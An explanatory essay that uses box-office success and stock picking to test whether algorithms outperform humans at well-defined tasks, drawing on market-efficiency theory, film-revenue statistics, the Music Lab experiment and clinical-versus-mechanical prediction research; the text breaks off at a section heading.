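# Do current algorithms outperform humans at well-defined intellectual tasks? Box-office success and stock selection as tests

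## The claim and the two tasks offered against it

Computer programs outplay every human at chess, and for decades they have done sums that no person could finish in a lifetime. People who study artificial intelligence (AI) disagree about whether programs also outperform humans at most other intellectual tasks, or at least most of the well-defined ones. The answer depends on which tasks one counts and which people the programs are compared with. Two tasks from an argument on LessWrong, an internet forum about reasoning and the risks of AI, make useful tests because anyone can look up the result afterwards. One is to make a film that sells a given amount in cinema tickets. The other is to pick, from a long list of company shares, the one that will gain most in a year.

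### The exchange

George3d6 (2019), in *Artificial general intelligence is here, and it's useless*, claimed that artificial general intelligence had already arrived. The term usually means software that can handle about as wide a range of mental work as a person can, but he was jokingly referring to people. He counted 7,714,576,923 such "algorithms", the world's population, most of them for hire at under two dollars an hour. The joke introduced a serious argument that a shortage of tools and resources holds back progress more than a shortage of minds does. The post went up on the forum on 23 October 2019, drew 22 comments, and was voted down to minus eight points.

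Daniel Kokotajlo, whom Lawfare now introduces as a former OpenAI researcher and the executive director of the AI Futures Project, posted a point-by-point rebuttal in the comments on *Artificial general intelligence is here, and it's useless*. He quoted its claim that billions of algorithms can do nearly every "intellectual task that can be well-defined by humans". He replied that it was debatable whether current algorithms are better than humans at the vast majority of such tasks, and he gave two examples. The first was to make a two-hour video that would earn "at least $10M at the box office this summer". The second was to tell him "which of these thousand stocks will yield the highest returns" over the next year if he invested his savings in it.

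Kokotajlo seems to have missed the joke that George3d6's billions of algorithms were people. George3d6 had claimed that people can do almost any task they can define, and Kokotajlo seems to have read this as a claim that software does those tasks better. George3d6 had also remarked that the algorithms can modify themselves, and Kokotajlo objected that many useful modifications "still require humans", which makes sense only if the algorithms are programs. Another commenter got the joke and complained only that George3d6 had skipped the word "artificial". The two tasks are a different kind of challenge to George3d6's actual claim, because hardly any human could do either of them.

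Neither task came up again. In his reply to the rebuttal, George3d6 discussed the purpose of his opening section, what he had meant by testing an AI, and the charge that his arguments proved too much. The rest of the thread was mostly about mathematical definitions of intelligence and the cost of copying software.

Whether software outperforms people at well-defined tasks remains a factual question, regardless of who asserted it in 2019. George3d6 himself held a narrow version of the claim. He wrote that algorithms had long outscored humans on IQ tests, though he thought such tests a poor measure of a machine. Predicting box-office success and picking stocks are also well-chosen examples, because people earn a living at both and the results are public.

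### What makes a task well-defined

A well-defined task is one whose inputs, permitted means and test of success someone has stated in advance, so that anyone can tell whether an attempt succeeded. The core of the idea is as old as the field. *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence*, the 1955 document that gave AI its name, calls a problem well-defined if a mechanical test can decide whether a proposed answer is valid. A year later the computer scientist John McCarthy, in *The Inversion of Functions Defined by Turing Machines*, put this into mathematics. A Turing machine, the standard abstract model of a computer, can carry out any such test. Number all the Turing machines, and write f_m(n) for the result that machine m gives when it starts from the number n. Let m be the test, n a proposed answer coded as a number, and r the verdict "correct". To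 solve the problem is then to find an n for which

f_m(n) = r

The solver has to work backwards through the test, from a passing result to an answer that produces it. McCarthy required the test to confirm a right answer in a finite number of steps but allowed it to run forever on a wrong one.

A problem can meet this definition and still be unsolvable, or solvable but hard. No general procedure can determine, for every m and r, whether a suitable n exists. McCarthy described a search that tries the numbers one after another, giving each a limited number of steps and returning to it later with more, so that one endless computation cannot block the rest. The search finds an answer whenever there is one and runs forever when there is none. It is also hopelessly slow, and McCarthy compared it to looking for a proof by checking every possible English essay.

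The stock task also shows that a well-defined task need not be predictable. It has only a thousand possible answers, which are easy to list, but testing them means waiting a year and ranking the returns, and the answer is due on the first day. McCarthy's search works by trial and error, so it can't help when no guess can be tested before the deadline. A blind guess has one chance in a thousand of being right. Doing better requires information available at the start, and share prices already reflect much of what investors know.

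The film task has too many possible answers to count, and each trial requires a cinema release. Outside events can also make a good answer fail. Kokotajlo was replying to a post from late October 2019, so "this summer" most naturally meant the summer of 2020, when the pandemic kept most American cinemas shut for much of the season.

Both tasks need tightening before they fully meet the definition. Kokotajlo set no budget for the film and no limit on means, and he did not specify whether the system may hire a director and a cast or whether its owner may buy the tickets. The task also measures takings rather than profit, so a film that cost $100 million and took $10 million would pass despite its heavy loss. The stock task is oddly strict, because only the single best performer counts. An adviser who named the second-best of 1,000 stocks would fail, although the investor would be delighted.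 One year is also only one trial. If a thousand people each name a different stock, one of them is bound to be right, and that person's success is no evidence of skill.

Many worthwhile problems have no such test. McCarthy's example was a problem with more or less satisfactory answers, where nobody can decide in a reasonable time whether a given answer could be improved. "Make a good film" is a problem of that kind. The attraction of using "Make a film that takes $10 million" instead is that it does have a test.

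### Better than whom?

Any verdict that a program outperforms humans needs a human comparator: an average person, a trained expert, the best expert, a team, or a market. In chess the choice has stopped mattering. Players carry Elo ratings, and someone rated D points above an opponent should take a share of the points equal to

1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400))

A serious amateur chess player has a rating of about 1500, the best human about 2840 and the best programs about 3700. The 860-point gap between the best human and the best programs implies that the program would score more than 99% in a match. This comparison is rough, since top programs earn their ratings mostly against one another. In 1997 the result still depended on which humans the program was compared with. Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov that year, played at an estimated 2850, which is far above a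 serious amateur and about level with the best human today.

Radiology is a less clear case. CheXNet, a 2017 program that detects pneumonia in chest X-rays, did better than three of the four radiologists in its developers' comparison. Fewer than one person in a hundred is a radiologist, so the program outperforms almost everybody. It also outperforms the typical radiologist, as far as a panel of four can show, but not the best one on the panel. People can therefore cite this result both for and against calling the program superhuman. Detecting pneumonia is also only one of a radiologist's many tasks.

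For stocks, the toughest comparator is the market as a whole, which a saver can buy through an index fund, a fund that holds a whole market by a fixed rule without selecting stocks by judgment. Professional fund managers are easier to beat than the market, and ordinary savers are easier still. An ordinary saver may do no better than chance, in which case a program that picks stocks at random would match the average human. A program could easily beat the typical saver and still do worse than the index fund.

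Perhaps neither humans nor machines can do the stock task well. In *Superintelligent*, Eliezer Yudkowsky grades machine performance within a domain as subhuman, par-human, weakly superhuman or strongly superhuman, which means better than all humans by a significant margin. He has a separate grade, optimal, for performance that nothing could improve on. His example is tic-tac-toe, where a perfect player still cannot force a win against a competent human. The stock task may be closer to tic-tac-toe than to chess. If almost nothing about next year's top-performing stock can be known in advance, a system that used all the available information might pick it only a few times in a thousand attempts. That system would be optimal, yet it would look hardly better than throwing a dart. Yudkowsky gives a stock prediction as an example of an implausible feat, namely foreseeing a 20% rise in Microsoft's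 stock six months ahead without private information.

Cost complicates the comparison further. *Superintelligence Reading Group*, a set of 2014 notes on the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, distinguishes a machine that matches a human at any price from one that does so at a human's price. OpenAI's o3 model is a later, clear example of the difference. It scored 87.5% on a set of visual puzzles called ARC-AGI, where paid online workers averaged about 64%, but it cost roughly $3,000 per puzzle, compared with about $5 for a person. A film task with no budget limit has the same problem, because enough spending on stars and advertising can probably push a mediocre film past $10 million.

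The claim that algorithms outperform humans at most well-defined tasks therefore has at least four readings, and the reading determines how far results on predicting box-office success and selecting stocks would support or weaken the claim.

| Reading | What it would take on the film task | What it would take on the stock task |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithms beat the average person on most tasks | Succeeding more often than a randomly chosen adult with the same money | Beating an ordinary saver's pick |
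| Algorithms beat the experts on most tasks | Succeeding more often than a typical professional producer | Beating a typical fund manager |
| Algorithms beat the best human on most tasks | Succeeding more often than the most successful studio | Beating the best investors |
| One system beats humans on most tasks | The system that makes the film must also do most other tasks | The system that picks the stock must also do most other tasks |

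The average-person reading is very easy to satisfy here. Almost no randomly chosen adult could bring a $10 million film to cinemas, so a program that nearly always failed might still outperform the average person. The one-system reading is much harder to satisfy than the others, which allow a separate program for each task, such as a chess engine for chess and CheXNet for X-rays. Specialised programs like these generalise poorly. If the rules of chess changed, a standard engine would need retraining or new code, while a strong human player would simply adapt.

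Under every reading, whether the claim holds for "most" tasks depends on how tasks are counted. Multiplying two given numbers is a well-defined task, there are infinitely many pairs of numbers, and a calculator beats any person on nearly all of them. If each pair counts as a task, the claim is true and uninteresting. If only the tasks people pay for count, the question is open. Two counterexamples could not refute a claim about most tasks, and Kokotajlo said only that the claim was debatable. His examples are more useful as samples of a class of tasks that have an exact score and whose outcome depends on what many other people decide to do, whether they are buying tickets or trading shares.

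### Predicting takings and producing a film

Kokotajlo used the verb "produce" for the film task. Predicting how much a given film will take is a related but different task, which could easily be substituted because it is much easier to study. A forecaster receives facts about a film that somebody else has made, such as its cast, budget and release date, and estimates its takings. A producer has to make the film, get it into cinemas and persuade people to pay to see it, so a flop is a failure for the producer even if a forecaster predicted it accurately.

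George3d6 made a similar distinction in medicine. Researchers can train a program to detect cancer, he argued, because they can check afterwards which patients had the disease. Training a program to cure cancer is much harder, because when a treatment fails nobody can see what another would have done. Old box-office figures have the same limitation, since they don't show what unmade films would have earned.

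Forecasting could still help with production. A system might generate a thousand scripts, forecast the takings of each and keep the one with the highest forecast. This works only if the forecasts stay accurate for the selected scripts. They may not, because picking the top score out of a thousand favours scripts whose merits the forecaster overrates. Kokotajlo raised the general principle, Goodhart's law, in the LessWrong thread. Under this law, a measure that tracks something well tends to stop tracking it once people optimise for the measure. Good forecasts of ordinary releases are therefore weak evidence that a system could make a hit.

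The human comparator also changes between forecasting a film's takings and making the film. One analyst can make the forecast, but a cinema film usually takes a large crew and a distributor, and much of their work is physical or commercial. A fair contest in filmmaking would set the system against a studio, or against one person with the same money and software. The stock task has no such gap between predicting and producing. One saver's purchase is too small to move a large company's share price, so the saver only has to pick the right stock.

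### Well-defined tasks and superintelligence

Before giving either example, Kokotajlo made a separate objection. He wrote that doing the tasks humans can define well is very different from doing "all strategically & economically relevant tasks", and that people who discuss superintelligence mean the latter. He referred readers to Bostrom, who defines a superintelligence as any intellect that far surpasses human cognitive performance "in virtually all domains of interest". AISafety.info's *What is "superintelligence"?* points out that "virtually all" excludes a program that excels only at chess.

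On this view, a system could win at most well-defined tasks and still fall short, because well-defined tasks and important tasks only partly overlap. Tic-tac-toe is perfectly defined but unimportant. Planning a long political campaign is important and draws on strategy and persuasion, which Bostrom counts among the abilities that matter, but no test can show in reasonable time that one plan was the best available. The film and stock-picking tasks are both well defined and important, since each has a clear test and is worth money to anyone who can do it reliably.

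## What theory says about the two tasks

A test can distinguish people from machines only if some people or some machines can pass it. If a program failed to predict a hundred coin tosses in a row, that wouldn't show that people are better at it, because people would fail too. Kokotajlo's two examples therefore differ in value as evidence. Producers make films that earn $10 million at the box office, but economists have argued for decades that almost nobody can reliably pick the stocks that will do best.

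### Bad luck and lack of skill

A forecast can fail for two reasons. The forecaster may lack data or a good method, which effort can put right, or the outcome may depend on chance, which limits every forecaster alike. Martin, Hofman and colleagues (2016), in *Exploring limits to prediction in complex social systems*, put the distinction into a simple model:

s = f(q) + ε

Here s is how well something does, q is its quality in a very broad sense, f converts quality into expected success, and ε is luck. Someone who knew q and f exactly would still be wrong by ε. The best score any forecaster can reach is

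R² = 1 − (variance of success among things of equal quality) / (variance of success among all things)

R² is 1 if quality alone determines the outcome and 0 if luck alone does. Tennis is near 1, roulette is near 0, and investing and business are somewhere in between.

Martin and colleagues then tried to forecast how many times Twitter users would pass on a link, using 852 million tweets from February 2015. Their best model reached an R² of 0.48. How widely a user's earlier posts had spread predicted the outcome almost as well as all their other information combined. They concluded that much of the remaining variation was probably chance. In a simulated network, a forecaster with perfect knowledge could do far better, but small errors in judging quality removed much of the advantage.

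The Twitter result suggests a limit to prediction, but the same plateau would appear if the models lacked a very important fact. Yan and Rahal (2024) generalize this objection in *On the Unknowable Limits to Prediction*. They argue that error is irreducible only relative to the information a forecaster has, and that nobody can tell what information will become available. The failure of every current method therefore can't prove that a stock or a film is unpredictable. They add that rewording an outcome changes how much chance it contains, so predicting whether someone will have a child is a different problem from predicting when.

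### Why share prices are hard to beat

With stocks, a skilled forecaster also has to compete with other skilled forecasters. Suppose a share trades at $100, but careful readers of public reports can tell it is worth $120. They all want to buy and none want to sell, which pushes the price up to about $120. The reports then no longer help anyone pick the share, because its price already reflects them. After that, only news can move the price, and traders would already have acted on any news they could foresee.

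The economist Eugene Fama called a market efficient if its prices "fully reflect all available information". Shares in such a market can still have different expected returns, because investors demand higher returns from riskier shares. But nobody can expect to earn an excess return by studying available information. An excess return is a return above a benchmark, such as an index, after allowing for risk.

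Taken literally, the argument undermines itself. Reading reports costs time and money. If prices already contained everything, readers would earn nothing for their trouble and would stop, and then nobody would be putting the information into prices. Grossman and Stiglitz (1980), in *On the Impossibility of Informationally Efficient Markets*, turned this paradox into a model. Traders choose between a safe asset and a risky one whose return is

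u = θ + ε

Any trader can pay a cost c to learn θ, but nobody can learn ε in advance. Traders who have paid buy more when θ is high, which raises the price, and everyone else tries to infer θ from the price. They can't do so exactly, because the amount of the asset on sale also varies at random. A high price may mean good news or just a short supply. What the price reveals is

w = θ − (aσ²/λ)(x − x̄)

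where x is the supply, x̄ its average, a the traders' aversion to risk, σ² the variance of ε, and λ the share of traders who have paid. The second term is noise, and doubling λ halves it. Each additional informed trader thus gives away more of θ to those who paid nothing.

Traders keep buying the information until those who have it are no better off, after its cost, than those who don't. Prices then remain slightly wrong, which lets informed traders earn back the cost of their research. If supply were fixed and the information were cheap enough to be worth buying, the market would have no equilibrium. The price would reveal θ to everyone as soon as anyone bought the information, so buyers would do better to stop, but once they had all stopped, someone would gain by buying it again.

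The model allows for a little skill at the stock task. A machine that could learn θ more cheaply than its rivals would profit. Grossman and Stiglitz found that cheaper information makes prices more informative, so the profit would shrink if everybody could use the machine.

A second constraint applies however clever the traders are. Sharpe (1991), in *The Arithmetic of Active Management*, divides investors into passive ones, who hold every share in the same proportions as the market, and active ones, meaning everybody else. Before costs, passive investors earn the market return, m. If they hold a fraction p of the market and the active investors earn A on average, then

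m = pm + (1 − p)A

and so A = m. Suppose the market returns 8%. The average actively managed dollar must also earn 8% before costs. If research and trading cost active investors 1% a year and an index fund charges 0.1%, they end up with 7% against the fund's 7.9%.

The proof does not depend on how intelligent traders are. If brilliant programs replaced every active trader, the average actively managed dollar would still earn the market return before costs and less than an index fund after costs. Sharpe points out that some traders can beat the index, provided they manage a minority of the actively managed money. Professional managers could even beat it as a group if amateurs underperformed by enough.

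In *Sharpening the Arithmetic of Active Management*, Pedersen (2018) found a gap in the proof. Companies issue new shares and indexes change their members, so passive funds have to trade too. An active trader can buy a share before it joins an index and sell it at a higher price to the funds that must own it. Active investors as a group can therefore modestly outperform passive ones. Pedersen is a principal at AQR Capital Management, an investment firm with an interest in the answer, but his logic is sound, and he leaves open how large the gain is in practice. The gap hardly affects Kokotajlo's task, because the list of stocks is fixed and the saver buys once.

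### An edge wears away

McLean and Pontiff (2016), in *Does Academic Research Destroy Stock Return Predictability?*, measured how much a known advantage fades by following 97 variables that earlier studies had linked to higher returns. Portfolios built on these variables earned on average 26% less in periods outside the original samples and 58% less after publication. At those rates, a strategy that made 10% a year in the original study would have made 7.4% in later data and 4.2% after publication. The 26% drop is an upper limit on how much of the original result came from searching the data until something turned up. McLean and Pontiff attribute the further 32 percentage points to investors who read the research and traded on it.

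AI could speed this up. *AI-Driven Alpha Decay* (Meng and Chen, 2026) models trading systems that learn from similar data. These systems find the same opportunities and compete away the profits, and their trading also distorts the patterns they learned from. In the model, a signal takes about 58 months to lose half its strength without AI, but about 18 months when 70% of institutions use AI and their signals largely agree. If every institution adopts the same kind of system, the net excess return is zero. These figures come from assumed parameters and simulations, so they illustrate the mechanism but don't measure its effect in real markets.

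A stock-picking program gets worse as its owner's rivals adopt it, whereas Deep Blue's chess moves would be just as strong if everyone owned a copy of the machine. A claim that software outperforms humans at picking stocks therefore needs a date and a description of who else was trading. The same unchanged program could beat the market one year and only match it a few years later.

### A thousand stocks

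Real skill might show up only slightly in Kokotajlo's version of the task. Suppose the returns of 1,000 stocks are independent and follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) with a standard deviation of 40 percentage points. If a forecaster rates every stock and the ratings have a correlation of 0.05 with the returns, they account for only 0.05², or 0.25%, of the variance in returns.

The highest of 1,000 draws from a normal distribution lies on average 3.24 standard deviations above the mean. The forecaster's top pick should therefore beat the average stock by

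0.05 × 3.24 × 40 ≈ 6.5 percentage points a year

Most investors would be delighted with that. But the best stock of the year will typically beat the average by 3.24 × 40, or about 130 points, and the top pick will rarely be that stock. For a stock at the top of both lists, a correlation of 0.05 multiplies a random guesser's 1-in-1,000 chance by roughly e^(0.05 × 3.24²), or 1.7. A fuller calculation gives 1.65, which means the forecaster would pick the best stock about once in 600 years.

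Even the average gain of 6.5 points is hard to detect, because a single stock's return varies so much. The pick would do worse than the average stock in about 44 years out of 100. After T years, the standard error of the average gain is 40/√T. For the expected gain to equal two standard errors, a common threshold for ruling out luck,

T = (2 × 40 / 6.5)² ≈ 150 years

Suppose the same forecaster buys equal amounts of the 100 highest-rated stocks. Their ratings average 1.75 standard deviations above the mean, so the expected gain falls to 0.05 × 1.75 × 40, or 3.5 points. The spread falls much further, to 40/√100, or 4 points. The wait is now (2 × 4 / 3.5)², or about 5 years.

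| Task given to the same forecaster | Expected result | Years until skill shows at two standard errors |
|---|---|---|
| Name the best of 1,000 stocks | Right once in 600 years; a blind guesser, once in 1,000 | Roughly 10,000 |
| Pick one stock and beat the average | 6.5 points a year ahead, with a spread of 40 | About 150 |
| Hold the top 100 equally and beat the average | 3.5 points a year ahead, with a spread of 4 | About 5 |

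The forecaster is equally skilled in every row, so the whole difference comes from how the task is worded. A real portfolio of 100 stocks would vary by more than 4 points and take longer to judge than the one in this example, because shares in the same industry tend to rise and fall together. Even after five years, about half of all forecasters with exactly this skill would fall short of two standard errors.

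Under Kokotajlo's wording, a forecaster can also do well without foresight by picking the most volatile stock. Suppose one of the thousand stocks has a spread of 80 points and the rest keep theirs of 40. That stock's average return is no higher, but it will be the year's best performer about once in 18 years. Someone who named the stock with the largest past swings every year would pick the winner thirty times as often as the skilled forecaster, but would make no more money than a blind guesser.

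### Why hits are hard to foresee

Film revenues have a heavy tail, which means that enormous values turn up far more often than a bell curve would allow. De Vany and Walls (1999), in *Uncertainty in the Movie Industry*, studied 2,015 films released between 1984 and 1996. In 1982–84 dollars, the films took an average of $17.0 million in American and Canadian cinemas, but the median film took only $6.9 million. A few blockbusters pulled up the average so far that 71% of films fell below it. Among films that took at least $40 million, the chance of exceeding x million was close to

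(40/x)^1.91

About 27% of the films that reach $40 million therefore go on to reach $80 million, and about 27% of those reach $160 million.

If the exponent is below 2, the variance of revenue is infinite, and the measured spread never settles down as more films come out, because a bigger hit eventually increases it again. De Vany and Walls's conclusion that revenue forecasts have "zero precision" goes too far, because the true exponent could easily be just above 2, where the variance is finite. Only about 8% of films passed $40 million, or some 160 in a sample of this size, which gives the exponent a standard error of about 0.15. For films without stars, their own estimate was 2.26.

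A heavy tail also doesn't prove that outcomes are unpredictable. City populations have a heavy tail, but anyone can forecast next year's population of Paris fairly well. Measuring how much of a hit's success is luck would require releasing the same film many times to similar audiences, each unaware of the other releases.

In *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*, Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006) tracked the popularity of the same songs through eight separate histories. Their website, Music Lab, offered 48 songs by unknown bands to 14,341 participants, most of whom came from a site for teenagers. Participants could listen to a song, rate it from one to five stars and download it. Some saw only the names of the bands and songs. The site randomly assigned the others to one of eight "worlds", where they also saw how many times earlier participants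 in that world had downloaded each song. The download counts in every world started at zero.

Salganik and colleagues ran the experiment in two forms. The first showed the songs in a grid in random order, and the second listed them in a column with the most downloaded at the top, which made popularity much more noticeable. They measured a song's quality by its share of downloads among visitors who could not see the download counts. They measured unpredictability by averaging the difference in a song's share between each pair of worlds.

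In both forms of the experiment, all eight worlds had a wider gap between popular and unpopular songs than the group without counts. A song's success also varied more from world to world than between random halves of that group. Both effects were stronger with the ranked list. The best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but almost any other outcome was possible. Because the worlds had the same songs and interchangeable audiences, a forecaster could not have predicted which world would favour which song by studying either. The researchers write that this limit applies "irrespective of how much skill or information one has".

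The experiment shows that social influence can make hits unpredictable, but it used songs that were free to download, so it doesn't show how large the effect is for films in cinemas. Salganik and colleagues expected social influence to be stronger outside the laboratory, where audiences also read reviews and see advertisements. However, films differ more in budget and publicity than these songs did, which gives a forecaster more information.

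### A threshold is easier than a figure

Kokotajlo asked only for a film that takes at least $10 million, which avoids most of the problems caused by the tail of the revenue distribution. A film that takes $11 million and one that takes $1 billion both count as one success, so a single blockbuster cannot distort the success rate. A forecaster can therefore estimate the chance of success even if the variance of revenue is infinite. De Vany and Walls also switched to this kind of test, estimating the chance that a film would take $50 million or more.

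Their figures show that it is easier to predict whether a film will pass a given sum than to predict how much it will take. Of the 326 films with a star, a quarter took less than $13.3 million and a quarter took more than $58.7 million. Someone who knew only that a film had a star would have made large errors in guessing its takings, but a bet that it would pass $10 million would have been right more than three times out of four. The star may not be the reason these films passed $10 million, since films with stars also had bigger budgets.

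Inflation lowers the threshold further. Ten million dollars in 2020 was worth about $3.9 million in 1982–84 money, and more than half of the 2,015 films grossed at least that much. That proportion is the base rate, the share of attempts that succeed, but it counts only films that reached cinemas, not unfilmed scripts or undistributed films.

An easy threshold can also make forecasts look more skillful than they are. Martin and colleagues describe a system that predicted with "high accuracy" which tweets would pass a set number of retweets, although a naive rule did extremely well on the same test. If 95% of a studio's films pass $10 million, a forecaster with no skill can be right 95% of the time by always predicting success.

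### What each task tests

The stock task mainly tests whether anyone can find information that the price doesn't already reflect. A program could read every company report, understand them perfectly and still gain nothing if enough other traders had understood them first. Failure would therefore be weak evidence about the program's intelligence. If the program succeeded consistently, that would be strong evidence of an advantage over other traders, but the advantage might be faster data or private information.

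Making a successful film requires many kinds of creative and commercial work, from the script to the publicity, and a failure in any one of them can ruin the project. If each of ten steps had an independent 90% chance of going well, only about 35% of projects would get through all ten. Film companies still make successful films every year, so a machine that kept failing with the same budget and staff would be doing worse than humans already do.

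Promotion makes the results of the film task harder to interpret. *Leading the Herd Astray* describes a later online music experiment with 12,207 participants, in which researchers inverted the songs' popularity ranking. For most songs, the false popularity became real over time. Advertising might similarly make a poor film popular by making it look popular, while a system with a better film but no distributor would fail the test.

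## Experts compared with formulas on past cases

The broadest evidence that algorithms outperform people is older than modern AI, and many of the algorithms are sums that can be done by hand. Since the 1920s, researchers have compared expert forecasts with simple formulas on questions such as which prisoners will break parole and which students will get good grades. They call a forecast clinical if a person weighs the facts by judgment, and mechanical if a fixed rule combines them.

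### Seventy years of comparisons

Grove and Meehl trace the comparison of experts with formulas back to a 1928 study of 3,000 offenders paroled in Illinois (*Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*, 1996). The sociologist Burgess took 21 facts about each offender, such as age and number of previous offences, and counted the ones that experts considered good or bad signs. Three prison psychiatrists also made forecasts. They were slightly better than the count at predicting who would succeed on parole and much worse at predicting who would fail, and they left many cases undecided.

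In 1943 Theodore Sarbin made a similar comparison with college counselors, who predicted the grades of new students. The counselors had each student's aptitude score, school record, results from several other tests, an eight-page personal form and an interview. An equation using only the aptitude score and school record predicted women's grades about as well as the counselors did, and it accounted for 8 percentage points more of the variation in men's grades than the counselors' predictions did.

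The psychologist Paul Meehl gathered about 20 comparisons of experts with formulas in his 1954 book *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction*. The formula did at least as well as the experts in all but one. Meehl judged that the experts did better in that one, but a later critic traced the result to a statistical error.

The largest count, *Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000), pooled 136 studies of human health and behavior. The formulas were about 10% more accurate than the experts on average. A study counted as a win for either side only if the gap was at least about as large as that between 60% and 50% of forecasts correct. *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (Kahneman and Klein, 2009) gives the final tally as 63 wins for the formulas, 8 for the experts and 65 studies too close to call. The share of studies that the formulas clearly won ranged from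 33% to 47%, depending on the method of analysis.

Almost half of the studies were ties, so formulas "match or beat" experts is a fairer summary than "beat". Grove and Meehl think it fair to credit ties to the formula, because a formula usually costs less. That makes sense for a hospital choosing between the two, but equal accuracy isn't evidence that algorithms outperform people. However, the experts had an advantage in most studies, because they had all the formula's information and more. The formula never had information that the experts lacked. Grove and Meehl found no field or profession in which the experts' eight wins clustered.

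*Mechanical Versus Clinical Data Combination in Selection and Admissions Decisions* (Kuncel, Klieger and colleagues, 2013) pooled 25 samples from 17 studies of employees and students. It compared how strongly formulas' and experts' forecasts correlated with later outcomes, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. For job performance, the average correlation was 0.44 for formulas and 0.28 for experts. For student grades, it was 0.58 for formulas and 0.48 for experts. If performance and forecasts both follow bell curves, the formula would pick the better of two random employees about 65% of the time, and the expert about 59%.

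Experts outperformed the formula in only one of the 25 samples. In that sample, faculty members judged 38 students and reached a correlation of 0.74, against 0.54 for the formula. These sample figures somewhat overstate the formulas' accuracy, because many studies chose the weights to fit the same people whose results they then "predicted". One formula reached 0.78 in a sample of 35 employees, which is small enough that a good fit can easily be luck. Under the strictest correction that Kuncel and colleagues applied, the formulas no longer outperformed the experts on two of the five outcomes, though the experts did not outperform them either.

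### Why a crude formula does so well

Regression, the usual way to build a formula, finds the weights that would have worked best on past cases. *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (Dawes, 1979) showed that the weights hardly matter. Dawes compared judges with formulas whose weights were equal, random, or copied from the judges' own past decisions. He and a colleague drew 10,000 sets of random weights for each task, fixing only the direction of each variable so that, for example, a higher test score always counted in a student's favor. The table gives the average correlation between forecast and outcome.

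| Task | Judges | Weights copied from the judges | Random weights | Equal weights | Regression weights, on new cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Telling psychosis from neurosis by a personality test | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| Illinois students' grades, predicted by other Illinois students | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| The same grades, predicted by Oregon students | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
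| Faculty ratings of Oregon students, predicted by the admissions committee | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.48 | 0.38 |

Even random weights did better than the judges in every row. The committee's 0.19 is shaky because it comes from only 23 students, but the other rows don't have that problem. Weights matter so little because formulas whose weights have the same signs mostly give similar results. For example, if X and Y are uncorrelated and have equal variance, X + 2Y and 2X + Y have a correlation of 0.80.

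A formula copied from a judge usually forecasts better than the judge. In the study of psychosis and neurosis, 26 of 29 clinicians were less accurate than the formulas copied from them. The formula keeps the judge's average policy and drops the day-to-day departures from it. Because dropping those departures usually improves the forecasts, they probably contain more error than insight.

For example, suppose that a student's final mark depends equally on test scores and school grades, plus some luck. The formula averages the two numbers. An admissions officer also weights them equally on average across all applicants, but not for each one. The officer puts three-quarters of the weight on the test score for Ana and Ben, then reads a newspaper story about exam cheating and puts three-quarters on school grades for Carl and Dina.

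| Applicant | Test score | School grades | Formula's forecast | Officer's forecast | Final mark |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 80 | 40 | 60 | 70 | 52 |
| Ben | 60 | 80 | 70 | 65 | 75 |
| Carl | 36 | 76 | 56 | 66 | 61 |
| Dina | 70 | 30 | 50 | 40 | 45 |

The formula's forecasts are off by 5.75 marks on average and the officer's by 9.5. The formula also correctly ranks Ben first, while the officer ranks him third. The officer's weights are right on average, so the whole loss in accuracy comes from changing them between applicants. In a larger group, if such changes add as much variation to the forecasts as the real differences between applicants do, a correlation of 0.50 falls to 0.50/√2, or about 0.35.

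Experts can be inconsistent for many reasons. They get tired, they remember the last case, and a striking detail can distract them from a dull but informative one. Kahneman and Klein mention baseball scouts who gave too much weight to how a player looked, and note that people often reach a different conclusion when they see the same file twice. A formula always gives the same answer for the same file, although this means it also repeats its mistakes.

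A few brilliant experts might still beat the formulas even if the average expert doesn't. Dawes found that 5 of the 29 clinicians beat the equal-weight formula and none beat the best regression formula. In another study, 43 bank loan officers tried to identify which 30 of 60 firms would go bankrupt within three years, and got 74% right on average. Sorting the firms by their ratio of assets to liabilities got 80% right, and only 9 officers did better. Dawes chose this ratio after the results were known, which favors it, but regression formulas tested on new cases also got about 78% right. On these tasks, then, algorithms outperform typical experts and most of the best ones.

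The formulas depend heavily on expert knowledge, however. Somebody had to know that aptitude scores and school records were worth including, and whether each should raise or lower the prediction. In one study, doctors examined biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, recorded several features of each, and rated overall severity. The overall ratings had almost no relation to how long the patients lived, but the features the same doctors had recorded did predict survival when a regression formula combined them. Dawes concluded that people are good at choosing and coding information and bad at combining it.

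### The broken leg

Meehl himself raised the best-known objection to relying on formulas. Suppose a formula gives a 90% chance that a professor will go to the cinema tonight, because he nearly always goes on this day of the week. Anyone who knows that he broke his leg this morning should ignore the formula. Experts notice rare, decisive facts like this, which a formula with two variables cannot take into account.

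The objection is correct about the professor, but experts see broken legs too often. Imagine a formula that answers yes-or-no questions and is right in 70% of ordinary cases. An expert overrules it in 10 of 100 cases, of which 2 involve a real broken leg and 8 only seem to. The expert corrects the formula's answer in the 2 real cases. In the other 8, overruling the formula turns about 5.6 right answers into wrong ones and 2.4 wrong answers into right ones. Overall, the expert gets 1.2 fewer answers right than the formula would have. Overruling helps only if the expert can pick out cases in which the formula is wrong more than half the time.

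The evidence suggests that experts seldom beat a formula by spotting "broken legs", the unusual facts it leaves out. Experts had extra information in most of the 136 studies, which gave them a chance to find such facts, but they outperformed the formula in only 8 of the 136. Kuncel and colleagues cite research showing that expert judgments add little or nothing to the forecasts of a good formula that already uses the same facts. In response to the concern that formulas go out of date, they cite earlier studies of managers to argue that the kinds of performance a job requires change little over time. They add that a formula keeps most of its accuracy when the ideal weights change, unless a variable that used to help starts to hurt.

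That answer is less convincing outside hiring and admissions. The pandemic summer of 2020 was a broken-leg case for the whole film industry. A formula based on earlier summers would have forecast normal ticket sales, and anyone following the news that April could have made a better forecast. Kahneman and Klein therefore want people to supervise any formula that replaces human judgment and to watch for changes in the conditions it depends on. They add that such supervisors tend to become passive and less alert.

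### When expert intuition deserves trust

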